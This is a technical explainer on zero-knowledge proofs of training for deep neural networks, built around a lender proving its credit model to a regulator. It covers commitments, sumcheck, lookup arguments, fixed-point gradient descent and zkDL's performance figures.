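# Zero-knowledge proofs of training for deep neural networks

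## What a proof of training is and the cryptography it uses

A zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT) is a cryptographic proof that a machine-learning model came from running a stated training algorithm on a fixed dataset. Whoever checks the proof learns nothing else about the model or the data. Garg, Goel and colleagues formally defined the notion in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. One of their motivating examples is a company that uses a model to decide on loans.

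Suppose such a lender has told its regulator that it trained its credit model by a declared method on a declared set of past loans. The regulator wants evidence, but the lender cannot hand over the loan records, which are confidential, or the model, which is a trade secret. An independent auditor could retrain the model and compare the result with the lender's, but the same group's slides, *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, list four problems with this: retraining is expensive, models keep changing, the company under audit pays the auditor, and some companies will not show a model even to an auditor. Even after an audit, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether the decision came from the audited model or from another one that the lender swapped in.

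With a zkPoT, the lender acts as the prover and the regulator as the verifier. The lender publishes short fingerprints of its dataset and its model, then proves that the declared training method produced the model from the dataset. Later proofs can refer to the same fingerprints, for instance to show that a particular refusal came from that model.

### Training in brief

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Here the input is an applicant's figures and the output is a predicted probability of default. A loss function expresses the gap between the predictions and the known outcomes as one number, the loss, which training is meant to reduce. In the forward pass, the training program runs a small group of records, called a mini-batch, through the network. In the backward pass, it works back from the loss through the layers and computes a gradient for each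 weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The weight update then moves each weight a short way against its gradient, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate, and the program goes on to the next mini-batch. A random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the records, so the same program run with another seed produces different weights.

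For logistic regression, the simple one-layer model that Garg and colleagues worked with, a whole training step fits on one line:

w_new = w_old − (a/B) · Xᵀ(f(X·w_old) − y)

X holds the B records of the mini-batch, y holds their true outcomes, a is the learning rate, and f maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if the mini-batch is one borrower who repaid (y = 0) and the model gave that borrower a 0.7 chance of default, the error is 0.7. If the borrower has a value of 2 for some feature and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight on that feature falls by 0.1 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.14. Deep networks have many layers, so their gradients take more computation, but each step still subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from the weights.

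### Commitments and Merkle trees

The fingerprints are commitments. The lender feeds its data m and some random bits r into a public function and publishes the short result, c = Com(m; r). The commitment is binding, so the lender cannot later produce different data that matches c. It is also hiding, which means that c reveals nothing about m. Hiding depends on the random bits, because without them anyone who suspected that m was one of a few candidates could fingerprint each candidate and compare the results with c.

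Many commitments use a hash function, which maps an input of any length to a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A Merkle tree uses hashes to commit to a long list. With four records, the prover hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, hashes these in pairs to get h₁₂ and h₃₄, and hashes those two together to get the root, which is the commitment. To open record 3, the prover shows the record along with h₄ and h₁₂, and the verifier recomputes the root. The number of extra hashes equals the height of the tree, which would be 18 for the 262,144 records in the dataset that Garg and colleagues used.

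A commitment prevents a lender from changing its loan data afterwards, but it does not guarantee that the data is genuine, because the lender can commit to loans that it invented.

### What makes a proof zero-knowledge

Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, explains the idea with a password. Alice picks a random password x and publishes its hash, z = h(x). Later she wants to convince Bob that she is the person who published z. Sending him x would convince him, but it would also let him pose as Alice. A zero-knowledge proof convinces Bob that Alice knows an x whose hash is z without helping him find x. In the lender's case, the dataset and the model take the place of the password.

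Such a proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. It must also be sound, meaning that a cheating prover can get a false statement accepted only with negligible probability. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines zero-knowledge as the existence of a simulator, a program that has no access to the secret but produces transcripts that no efficient observer can tell from real ones. Because the verifier could run the simulator itself, it learns nothing about the secret from the real exchange.

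Soundness usually has to be a little stronger than this. An input with the hash z typically exists whether or not Alice knows it, so proving that one exists would be useless to Bob. Alice has to prove that she knows one, just as the lender has to prove that it knows a dataset matching its commitment. Strictly speaking, most practical systems are arguments rather than proofs, because convincing "proofs" of false statements exist but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing power.

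A proof is succinct if it is much smaller, and much faster to check, than the computation it covers. It is non-interactive if it consists of a single message, which the regulator can file and a court can check years later without contacting the lender. Many protocols are first designed to be interactive, with the verifier sending random challenges. The Fiat–Shamir transformation makes them non-interactive by having the prover compute each challenge as a hash of everything sent so far, so the prover cannot choose it freely. A system with all of these properties is called a zk-SNARK, short for zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge.

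### From a computation to equations

The prover first rewrites the computation as equations over a finite field, which here means the integers modulo a prime p. Results wrap around at p, so with p = 101 the sum 60 + 60 equals 19. Real systems use far larger primes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives sizes of 31 to 64 bits for recent small-field systems and about 256 bits for those built on elliptic curves.

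Take the computation y = (a + b) · c. Giving the intermediate result a name, t, splits it into two simple equations:

t − a − b = 0

t · c − y = 0

The verifier sees y, and the prover also knows the private values a, b, c and t, which are called the witness. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as C(x, w) = 0, where C is a circuit of additions and multiplications, x is the public input and w is the witness. For a training step, the witness includes the records, the weights, the gradients and all the activations, which are the intermediate values of the forward pass. Weights are fractions but a field has only integers, so the prover stores the weights as fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale.

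*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a proof system for models built from decision trees, points out that a dishonest prover can exploit wraparound. The prover deliberately pushes an intermediate value past the modulus, so that the equations hold in modular arithmetic but not in ordinary arithmetic. A sound proof must therefore also show that the values stay within range.

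To check every equation one by one, the verifier would have to see the witness and redo all the work. Proof systems avoid this by using the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points. According to lecture notes from MIT, if a prover sends a false polynomial and the verifier tests it at a random point of the field F, the verifier detects the falsehood with probability at least 1 − d/|F|.

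### Sumcheck on four terms

Sumcheck applies this fact to sums. Suppose the prover holds four numbers and claims that they add up to 21. Two bits are enough to label them:

f(0,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 5, f(1,0) = 4, f(1,1) = 9

The polynomial f(x,y) = 3 + x + 2y + 3xy is the only one that is linear in each variable and takes these four values. It is called the table's multilinear extension. It also has values at points outside the table, such as (10, 4), and the protocol depends on them. All arithmetic below is modulo 101.

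In round one, the prover keeps x as a variable, sums over y, and sends g₁(x) = f(x,0) + f(x,1) = 8 + 5x. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 8 + 13 = 21, as claimed. It then picks a random value for x, say 10, and computes g₁(10) = 58. The prover now has to show that f(10,0) + f(10,1) = 58, which is a sum of two terms instead of the original four.

In round two the prover sends g₂(y) = f(10,y) = 13 + 32y, and the verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 13 + 45 = 58. The verifier then picks a random y, say 4, and gets g₂(4) = 141, which is 40 modulo 101. The last step is to check that f(10,4) is also 40 modulo 101, which it is, since 3 + 10 + 8 + 120 = 141.

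If the prover lies and claims a total of 22, it has to send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 22, such as 9 + 4x. That line crosses the true one only at x = 1. At x = 10 it gives 49, while the true line gives 58, so the prover has to defend a new false claim in round two. The lie goes undetected only if a random point lands where a false line crosses the true one, and over two rounds the chance of that is at most about 2 in 101. In a field of realistic size, the chance is negligible.

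The verifier saves more work as the sum grows. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and according to a blog post on the protocol by ZKProof (2020), the verifier does a constant amount of work per round and evaluates f once at the end. The prover's work stays within a constant factor of the work needed to compute the sum.

If f encodes the lender's secret weights, the regulator cannot do that last evaluation, f(10,4), without seeing them. A polynomial commitment solves this problem. The prover commits to f before the protocol starts, and at the end opens the commitment at the one random point, with a short proof that the value is correct. The prover must commit first because a prover who knew the point in advance could build a false f that passes the check there. Plain sumcheck also leaks information, since the verifier learns from g₁(0) = 8 that the first two numbers add up to 8. Zero-knowledge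 versions hide the round messages with random masks or further commitments.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each entry C[i,j] of a matrix product C = AB is the sum of A[i,k] · B[k,j] over all k. For two 4 × 4 matrices, each sum has four terms, as in the example above.

The verifier does not check the entries one at a time. It treats all three matrices as tables, takes their multilinear extensions, and picks a random point (r₁, r₂). If C is correct, then

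C(r₁, r₂) = Σₖ A(r₁, k) · B(k, r₂)

and if C is wrong in even one entry, the two sides almost certainly differ. Sumcheck then reduces the sum over k to one random point r₃, where the verifier needs just two values, A(r₁, r₃) and B(r₃, r₂). Each term is now a product of two extensions, so the prover's messages are quadratics instead of lines, and three field elements describe each one.

In Georgetown University's *Lecture 5*, multiplying two 1024 × 1024 matrices in the ordinary way took 2.17 seconds. The sumcheck proof took the prover another 0.03 seconds and the verifier 0.09 seconds, with 264 bytes of protocol messages. These timings are for a verifier who may see the matrices, and they exclude commitments and zero-knowledge, which account for much of the overhead in a real system. Freivalds published a test in 1979 that takes even less computation. The verifier multiplies both sides of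 AB = C by a random vector and compares the results, and the prover does no extra work. But the verifier needs all of C for this test. In training, C is usually an intermediate result that the verifier doesn't need and must not see, and sumcheck works without sending it.

### Lookup arguments

Besides additions and multiplications, a network applies non-linear functions between its layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These functions take many field equations to express. With a lookup argument, the prover instead proves that every value it used appears in a public table.

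Let the table be 0, 1, 2, 3 and let the prover's secret list be 2, 0, 2, 3. The prover counts how often each table entry occurs in the list, which gives 1, 0, 2, 1, and commits to the list and the counts. The verifier sends a random number β, and the prover shows that

1/(β+2) + 1/β + 1/(β+2) + 1/(β+3) = 1/β + 0/(β+1) + 2/(β+2) + 1/(β+3)

The left side sums over the secret list, and the right side sums over the table with its counts. In ordinary fractions with β = 1, both sides equal 23/12. If the list contained a 7, the left side would have a term 1/(β+7), and no choice of counts on the right could match it except at a few values of β. Sumcheck can verify both sums without opening the list.

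This small table is enough for the range check that prevents the overflow trick. For ReLU, the table holds pairs of an input and its output: (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2). A prover trying to pass off 1 as the ReLU of −1 would need the pair (−1, 1), which is not in the table. Another random challenge merges each pair into a single number, and the rest of the check works as before. The computation required grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table.

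### Why training is harder to prove than a prediction

The lender proves a credit decision by proving one forward pass. The weights are the same for every applicant, so the lender can commit to them once and reuse the commitment.

Training changes the weights at every step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, note that each step adds a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update to what the prover must prove, so proving time grows with the length of the run. The backward pass takes more computation than the forward pass because each forward product of weights and activations requires two backward products, one for the gradients of that layer's weights and one for the gradient passed to the layer below. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, often keeps state between steps as well. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps two running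 averages for every weight. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a design for recording training runs, therefore commits to the weights, the optimizer's state and the data at each step, and warns that a naive choice of commitments would make the record prohibitively long.

All of this makes the witness larger. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to the model, allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total for a model with 7 billion weights. The proof fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because the prover works through the layers one at a time. The prover also has to commit to this data, which is slow. Committing to a single polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients (about 270 million) and proving it takes 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

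For some models, a proof can skip the training steps. Linear regression has a formula for the best possible weights, and Garg and colleagues describe an earlier system that only checked the final model against that formula. Neural networks have no such formula, and their training rarely ends at the best possible weights, so checking the final weights cannot show that the lender followed the declared method.

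Training takes thousands of steps. The proof must show that each step is valid and that it starts from the weights and optimizer state the previous step produced. Without the second check, a dishonest lender could splice together steps from different runs. To spare the regulator from checking thousands of proofs one by one, the prover must also merge them, using techniques known as recursion and folding.

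## What exactly is proved, and what makes the proof secure

Before building a proof, the lender has to agree with the regulator on the exact statement to prove. Garg and colleagues start from a public learning algorithm that takes data and randomness and outputs a model. The randomness covers everything the program would otherwise leave to chance, so the same inputs always give the same model. The lender claims to know a dataset D, a model M, training randomness r, and the random bits s and t that hide the commitments, such that

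c_D = Com(D, r; s)

c_M = Com(M; t)

M = Train(D, r)

The regulator sees the two commitments, c_D and c_M, and the training specification, which defines the function Train. Everything else is the witness. In cryptography, a relation is a condition that links public values to a witness.

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and is trained for one step at a learning rate of 0.1. The dataset D contains one borrower, who repaid and whose only feature has the value 2. The untrained model predicts a 0.5 chance of default, so the step moves the weight to 0 − 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = −0.1. Once the lender has committed to D, −0.1 is the only weight it can prove came from this training.

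The third line concerns only inputs and outputs, so a proof can use any check that succeeds exactly when M = Train(D, r). For tree-based models, Melissaris and colleagues check the finished trees from the leaves up, without re-running the training.

### What the guarantees rule out

Garg and colleagues require completeness with probability 1, so the regulator can attribute a failed proof to a mistake or a lie rather than to chance.

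Knowledge soundness is the stronger form of soundness, which requires the prover to know a witness, here one that satisfies all three lines. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) defines "know" by requiring that every efficient prover have a corresponding extractor, an efficient program that outputs a valid witness whenever that prover's proof passes. The lender must have had the dataset if a program working from the lender's own computation can produce it.

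For the lender, this rules out the shortcuts that Melissaris and colleagues list: shipping a hand-crafted model, mixing in unauthorized data, or skipping parts of training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds reordered optimizer updates and altered settings to the list.

Garg and colleagues use a slightly different definition of soundness, which assumes that the trainer computed the data commitment honestly and requires that no efficient prover can then get a different model accepted. A regulator who distrusts the lender will want a stronger guarantee. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) also counts soundness as broken if the verifier accepts a proof with an invalid commitment. Knowledge soundness covers this case too, because the witness has to open the commitments.

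Waiwitlikhit and colleagues produce a proof for every training step, and one forgery would break the whole chain, so a long run gives a dishonest prover many chances to cheat. They calculate that a run with millions of steps reduces security by about 25 bits. To keep the overall chance of a forgery near 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, the chance of forging any one proof or breaking any one hash must be no more than about 1 in 2¹²⁵.

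Soundness also depends on writing the right equations. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, found that a verifier for linear regression did not check that the errors used in the gradient agreed with the committed labels, and added the check. Without it, a prover could compute gradients from errors unrelated to those labels.

Zero-knowledge protects the lender's loan records and model weights. Garg and colleagues require the simulator to imitate the commitments as well as the proof, so neither helps the regulator reconstruct a record or a weight. The guarantee does not cover the model's behaviour. Liang and colleagues note that trained models can memorize and leak examples, so the lender's later predictions may still reveal something about its borrowers.

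Garg and colleagues also require the proof's size to grow more slowly than the training time. But they let the verifier's work grow in proportion to the training time, so a system can meet their definition even if checking the proof doesn't take much less computation than retraining.

### Choices that change the statement

Two systems that meet this definition can prove quite different things, depending on what Train includes and who chooses the inputs.

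The regulator has to know Train to check the equations. In Garg and colleagues' work, its specification includes the architecture, the number of steps, the learning rate and the batch size. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) points out that the training process is often a trade secret too, and that proofs of training do not hide it, because the equations encode the architecture. The paper suggests that a regulator could check the proof privately and publish only a certificate.

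Decision trees need extra care because the algorithm learns each tree's shape from the data. Melissaris and colleagues found that earlier proofs leaked this shape, and hide it by filling pruned positions with dummy nodes.

The systems below all publish commitments to the training data. They differ in what else the verifier sees.

| System | The verifier also sees | The prover keeps private |
|---|---|---|
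| Garg and colleagues | Architecture, training settings, starting weights | Records, trained weights |
| Melissaris and colleagues | Numbers of records, features and trees; tree depth; training settings | Records, trees, intermediate values |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Architecture | Training examples, trained weights |
| Sharma | Trained weights; which records belong to another party's dataset | Features and labels |

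The starting weights matter as much as the settings. If the lender could start from any weights, it could first train on undeclared records, then prove a short, honest run on the declared ones. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises this problem for developers who claim to have trained only on data from a shared public trust. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues require the run to start from random weights or a public pre-trained model. In *zkDL* (2023), the prover commits to the starting weights together with the data. This stops the prover from changing the weights later but does not show where they came from.

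The relation doesn't record when the data was committed, but the timing matters. In the one-weight example, suppose the lender wants a weight of +0.3 and has not yet committed to any data. It can invent a borrower with a feature value of 6 who defaulted. Honest training then gives 0 − 0.1 × 6 × (0.5 − 1) = +0.3, and the proof passes.

A timestamp on a public ledger shows that the commitment existed by a certain date, but the lender could have finished training before then. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore have the trainer publish a commitment to each example before drawing the order of the examples from a public source of randomness. The trainer cannot know the order in advance, so the proved run must come after the commitment. Liang and colleagues apply the same idea to testing by having the trainer commit to the weights before the auditor picks the test data, so that the trainer cannot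 fit the model to the test.

If the specification fixes the number of training steps, the lender can stop training at only one point. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, do not fix this number. Their system, Kaizen, produces a commitment to the current model after every step, along with a proof that covers all the training so far. This suits developers who stop when the model seems good enough, but it also lets the lender choose which of thousands of intermediate models to release. The specification would have to include a stopping rule to remove that choice.

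By default, the trainer supplies the randomness and commits to it, so a dishonest trainer can try many seeds and keep the model it likes best. Garg and colleagues note that the verifier could supply the randomness instead. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues also consider public random beacons and hashes of the data, and find drawbacks in each.

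### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof ties the model to a dataset, but the dataset may be false. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list data poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data, as a limitation of their protocol. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes providers who forge the committed dataset from its threat model. A later test of the model may also miss the problem. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model honestly trained on data of the provider's choosing can pass an audit and still fail on fresh data.

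One remedy is to have a third party sign the records. Garg and colleagues describe this for a small model trained on the outputs of a large one. The large model's operator signs its outputs, and the prover shows in zero-knowledge that it holds valid signatures on the committed inputs. Garg and colleagues expect this to take much less work than proving the training itself. A credit bureau could sign loan records in the same way, but the regulator would have to trust the bureau, and the signatures would not reveal whether the lender had left records out.

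A proof also does not show that the specification is any good. If the declared loss function ignores errors on small loans, or if the run is too short for the model to learn much, the proof still passes. The regulator can at least read a public specification and object to it. Choices the lender makes before training are harder to see. Training usually begins from a finished table of numbers, after someone has decided how to fill in missing incomes and which applicants to drop. Balan and colleagues found that current pipelines do not make this preparation fully verifiable.

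The relation also covers only one model. The lender may have trained fifty, with different settings or seeds, and discarded forty-nine. The proof for the one it kept would look the same as if the lender had never trained the others.

### Attaching other proofs to the same commitments

The lender ties a refusal to the model from the training proof by proving that it knows a model that opens c_M and outputs a refusal for the applicant's figures. It can prove facts about its data in the same way, using c_D.

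Waiwitlikhit and colleagues generalize this into a two-stage protocol called ZkAudit. The provider first proves the training. An auditor can then name any function of the data and the weights, and the provider publishes its output with a proof that the output was computed from the committed values. In one test, they proved whether any of 1,020 flower photographs resembled a rights holder's picture, for $108, or about 10 cents an image. In another, they estimated where a film recommender ranked a given film, to within 5 percentage points, for 42 cents. Because the output is public, and a function could return the training data itself, the auditor has to choose a function that the provider can accept.

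Proofs combine in this way only if they refer to the same data, which is easy to get wrong. Sharma considers a bank that suspects a fintech company of training a credit model on its customer records. The bank publishes a commitment to its records before training. The company must then prove that it trained correctly and show, for every record it used, whether it belongs to the bank's set. The membership check adds about 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record.

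The training proof uses one commitment for each column of the table, while the membership proof uses one for each row. The protocol doesn't ensure that the rows and columns come from the same table, so a dishonest company could in principle train on one table and answer the membership questions from another. Sharma assumes that the two tables are the same and calls closing this gap the highest priority for further work.

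Balan and colleagues want to link proofs from the raw data to the final prediction, using each stage's output commitment as the next stage's input. In 2025 they knew of no system that did this.

### The competing views

Researchers disagree about how much a developer should have to prove, and about whether it takes a cryptographic proof at all.

- Abbaszadeh and colleagues want one short proof that the entire training process was correct, however many steps it took.
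- *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes proving only the stage in which a developer adapts an existing model, and binding that proof to a declared data policy.
- Tan and colleagues would prove that the finished model lies close to the mathematically best one for its data, since a correct process can still give a biased result.
- Liang and colleagues would prove the score that a committed model reaches on an auditor's test data, because proving every step of a large language model's training is too expensive.
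- Others prove that training kept one particular rule, as in Confidential-PROFITT, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that certifies fairness constraints on decision trees.
- In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, each participant would prove that its own update followed the agreed algorithm.
- The designers of zkMLaaS and VeriML, two systems that Balan and colleagues review, settle for probabilistic assurance and prove only a random sample of the steps.
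- Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, look for non-cryptographic checks on the training record that fit the way developers already train large models.
- Supporters of trusted hardware would rely on a processor that isolates the training program and signs a statement of what code it ran.

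## Proving every step: gradient descent as arithmetic in a finite field

Proving every training step matters because one false step can undo all the others. Suppose the lender proves 9,999 of its 10,000 updates and the regulator takes the last one on trust. The lender can then use that update to replace the trained weights with any others it likes. If the regulator instead checks a random 1% of the steps, it has a 99% chance of missing the replacement.

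Proof-of-learning is a non-cryptographic scheme in which the verifier re-runs parts of the training between saved checkpoints. *zkDL* argues that this scheme aims to catch developers who want to use less computing power than honest training takes, but a developer who wants to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) may be willing to use as much or more.

The price of this certainty is that the prover has to express every operation of every step as equations over a finite field.

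### One weight, one step

In a model that multiplies its input by a single weight, a fixed-point scale of 256 turns a weight of 0.5 into the integer 128 and an input of 1.25 into 320. Their product, 40,960, includes the scale twice, once from each factor, so the prover divides by 256 to return to the usual scale. The output is 160, which represents 0.625. This division is called rescaling, and fixed-point arithmetic needs it after almost every multiplication.

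Let the target be 0 and the loss be half the squared difference between output and target. The derivative of that loss with respect to the output is just the difference, 160. The gradient for the weight is the difference times the input, 160 × 320 / 256 = 200, or about 0.78. With a learning rate of 26, which is about 0.1, the update is 26 × 200 = 5,200 before rescaling. This time the division leaves a remainder:

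5,200 = 20 × 256 + 80

The weight falls by 20, from 128 to 108, or about 0.42.

A field has no operation for rounding a quotient, so the prover supplies the quotient 20 and the remainder 80 as part of the witness, and these must satisfy the verifier's equation, 5,200 = 256 × 20 + 80. A dishonest prover could also satisfy the equation with a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 5,200, which would leave the weight unchanged. The prover must therefore also prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 255.

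The quotient needs a limit too, because arithmetic in the field wraps around. If the field were the integers modulo 10,007, a quotient of 59 and a remainder of 103 would also pass, since 59 × 256 + 103 = 15,207, which equals 5,200 modulo 10,007. The remainder is in range, but the weight would drop to 69. Limiting the quotient to at most 38 prevents this, because 38 × 256 + 255 = 9,983, which is below 10,007. Fields used in practice are far larger, but the proof needs the same check.

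How the prover rounds also affects how well the model learns. If it always discards the remainder, a gradient of 9 (about 0.035) gives 26 × 9 = 234, which is less than 256, so the weight stays where it is. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues round to the nearest integer instead. To divide a by c, they prove that

2a + c = 2c · b + r, with r at least 0 and less than 2c

For a = 234 and c = 256, the left side is 724 = 512 × 1 + 212, so b is 1 and the weight changes. Switching three image classifiers from this method to rounding down lowered their accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points.

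Even with rounding to the nearest integer, a gradient of 4 produces no update, because 26 × 4 = 104 is less than half of 256. At this scale and learning rate, the model cannot learn from any gradient below about 0.02. At a scale of 65,536, which zkDL uses, the threshold drops to about 0.00008, but every range check must cover more values.

### From one weight to a layer

A layer does the same arithmetic with matrices. Let A hold the layer's inputs for a mini-batch, one record per row, and let W hold its weights. Let E be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output Z, which is usually known as the error. Then

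Z = A · W (forward pass)

E_back = E · Wᵀ (error passed back to the layer's inputs)

G = Aᵀ · E (weight gradient)

W_new = W − a · G (update)

In the last layer, with the squared loss, E is the output minus the target, as in the example.

The first three equations are matrix products, so sumcheck can reduce each one to the values of two matrices at a random point. The transposes add no work, because the extension of Wᵀ at (r₁, r₂) equals the extension of W at (r₂, r₁). One commitment to W therefore serves both the forward pass and the error, and one commitment to A serves both the forward pass and the weight gradient.

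Sumcheck makes matrix products easy to prove, so most of the difficulty is in operations on single entries, such as rescaling. In a layer with 1,024 inputs, 1,024 outputs and a mini-batch of 64, the forward product takes 67 million multiplications but only 65,536 rescalings, because the prover can add up all the products for an entry before rescaling it. The weight gradient needs just over a million more rescalings, one for each entry.

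### ReLU and its derivative

The derivative of ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the backward pass either keeps the error unchanged or sets it to zero. The two cases are hard to tell apart in a finite field because −3 is represented as p − 3, and nothing marks that number as negative.

The prover solves this by writing each value in binary, with a negative weight on the top bit. In four bits the weights are 1, 2, 4 and −8, so 5 is 1 + 4 and −3 is 1 + 4 − 8. The top bit, s, is 1 exactly when the number is negative. For an input z and an incoming error e, two multiplications cover both passes:

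output = (1 − s) · z

error passed back = (1 − s) · e

For z = −3, both results are 0, and for z = 5, both values pass through unchanged. The prover must also show that the weighted bits add up to z and that each supposed bit b satisfies b · (b − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1.

zkDL packages this method as a protocol named zkReLU and uses the same bits for rescaling. The low bits of the unscaled number are the remainder, the high bits are the quotient, and the top bit of the remainder decides whether to round up. In the weight update above, the remainder 80 is 01010000 in binary. Its top bit, worth 128, is 0, so the quotient stays at 20, whereas a remainder of 200 would have raised it to 21. The number of bits also limits the range. With random multipliers, zkReLU merges all these checks into one sumcheck, so the prover has to open the large table of bits only once.

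Earlier provable training systems avoided the problem by replacing ReLU with squaring or a polynomial approximation, which changes the network the developer trains. zkReLU proves the exact function, but the prover has to commit to dozens of bits for every activation and every error. *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, a University of Waterloo project page, lists zkReLU as superseded by the lookup argument in a later system, zkLLM.

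### Softmax

A classifier with more than two classes usually ends in a softmax, which turns a list of scores x into probabilities:

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The exponential can come from a lookup table, but the division is easy to get wrong in fixed-point arithmetic. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues show this with two classes whose true probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. At a scale of 1,000, the exponentials are 500 and 1,000, and their sum is 1,500. Dividing directly and rounding gives 0 and 1, which loses almost all the information. Dividing the sum by the scale first gives 1.5, which rounds to 2, so the probabilities come out as 250 and 500, a quarter too low. They solve this by multiplying the exponentials by the scale a second time, so that 500,000 / 1,500 gives 333 and 1,000,000 / 1,500 gives 667.

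They also subtract the largest score from every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but keeps every exponential at or below 1. The prover proves that c is the larger of a and b by showing that (c − a) · (c − b) = 0, so c equals one of them, and that neither c − a nor c − b is negative. When they removed these softmax optimizations, values left the provable range and training failed.

With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, the error at the output is the predicted probabilities minus the true labels, so the backward pass needs no further exponentials there. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that neither zkDL nor Kaizen implements softmax. zkDL trains its image classifier with squared loss instead of cross-entropy.

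### Momentum and Adam

Plain gradient descent forgets each gradient after using it. Momentum keeps a decaying sum v of past gradients and moves the weight by that:

v_new = 0.9 · v + g

w_new = w − a · v_new

The prover now has to commit to one more number per weight, rescale once more, and link v from each step to the next, as it does with the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes this optimizer state in the witness.

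Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradients and v for their squares. Apart from a correction for the early steps, it moves the weight by a · m / (√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A field has no square root that is usable here, so the prover supplies a whole number s as the root of V and proves that V = s² + r, with r between 0 and 2s. For V = 5,200, the root is 72 and the remainder is 16, because 72² = 5,184. With 71 the remainder would be 159, above the limit of 142, so only 72 passes. The prover handles the division like a rescaling, except that the divisor is secret, so it has to prove that the remainder is smaller than a number the verifier cannot see.

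Adam also needs more precision than the other operations. Its usual rule for v is 0.999 · v + 0.001 · g². At a scale of 256, the factor 0.001 rounds to 0, so v never changes. At 65,536 the factor no longer rounds to 0, but the square of a gradient of 0.001 still does, and so does the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. The update would then divide by zero for a weight with only small gradients. A proof of Adam therefore has to store v at a finer scale than the weights.

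Published measurements give little information about this overhead. Waiwitlikhit et al. and Liao et al. both proved training with plain gradient descent, and zkDL leaves the choice of optimizer open.

### zkDL: stacking layers and steps

A common way to prove a layered computation is to start at the output and work back one layer at a time. Each layer's proof ends in a claim about that layer's input, which the next proof must then prove. Training takes thousands of steps with many layers each, and this method proves all of them in sequence.

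zkDL breaks up the sequence. Since ReLU already forces the prover to commit to the values on both sides of it, each layer's inputs and outputs are fixed before the proof begins. The prover can then prove the layers in any order, or all together. The paper's name for this arrangement is FAC4DNN, short for a flat arithmetic circuit for deep neural networks.

The prover stacks operations of the same shape. In the network that zkDL tests, seven weight matrices of 1,024 × 1,024 connect the eight hidden layers, so 16 training steps contain 112 forward products of the same size. The prover pads these to 128 and treats them as one table with an extra index for each product's position. The verifier's challenge gives each product a random coefficient, so an error in one cannot cancel an error in another. Seven rounds of sumcheck over the new index reduce the 128 products to one, which the ordinary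 protocol then proves. The same method works for the backpropagated errors, the weight gradients and the ReLU checks.

The reported speed depends on the version of the paper. The abstract of the first version, which IACR (2023), the International Association for Cryptologic Research, listed in July 2023, gave less than a minute per step for a 16-layer network with 200 million weights. The December 2023 revision reports less than a second per step for a smaller network, with eight hidden layers and about 10 million weights. It was measured on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an A100 data-centre GPU. These are its averages per training step for mini-batches of 64:

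| Steps proved together | Proving time | Checking time | Commitments | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: one layer at a time | 49 s | 46 s | 750 kB | 85 kB |
| 1 | 6.2 s | 6.3 s | 270 kB | 12 kB |
| 16 | 0.84 s | 0.84 s | 61 kB | 0.88 kB |
| 1,024 | 0.86 s | 0.19 s | 8.7 kB | 0.033 kB |

A single step takes 6.2 seconds to prove on its own. The time per step drops below a second only when the prover handles 16 or more steps together, and it stops falling beyond 16 because the GPU runs out of memory.

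Stacking shrinks the proof and the commitments within a block of steps, but each block still needs its own, and the prover still commits to the weights, gradients and ReLU bits of every step. At the best rates in the table, a run of 100,000 steps would take about 24 hours to prove and more than 5 hours to check, with about 870 megabytes of commitments. Checking is slow because the verifier works mostly in sequence and gains little from the GPU. Putting the whole run into one block would shrink the proof and commitments further, but the prover would have to keep every intermediate version of the model until the end.

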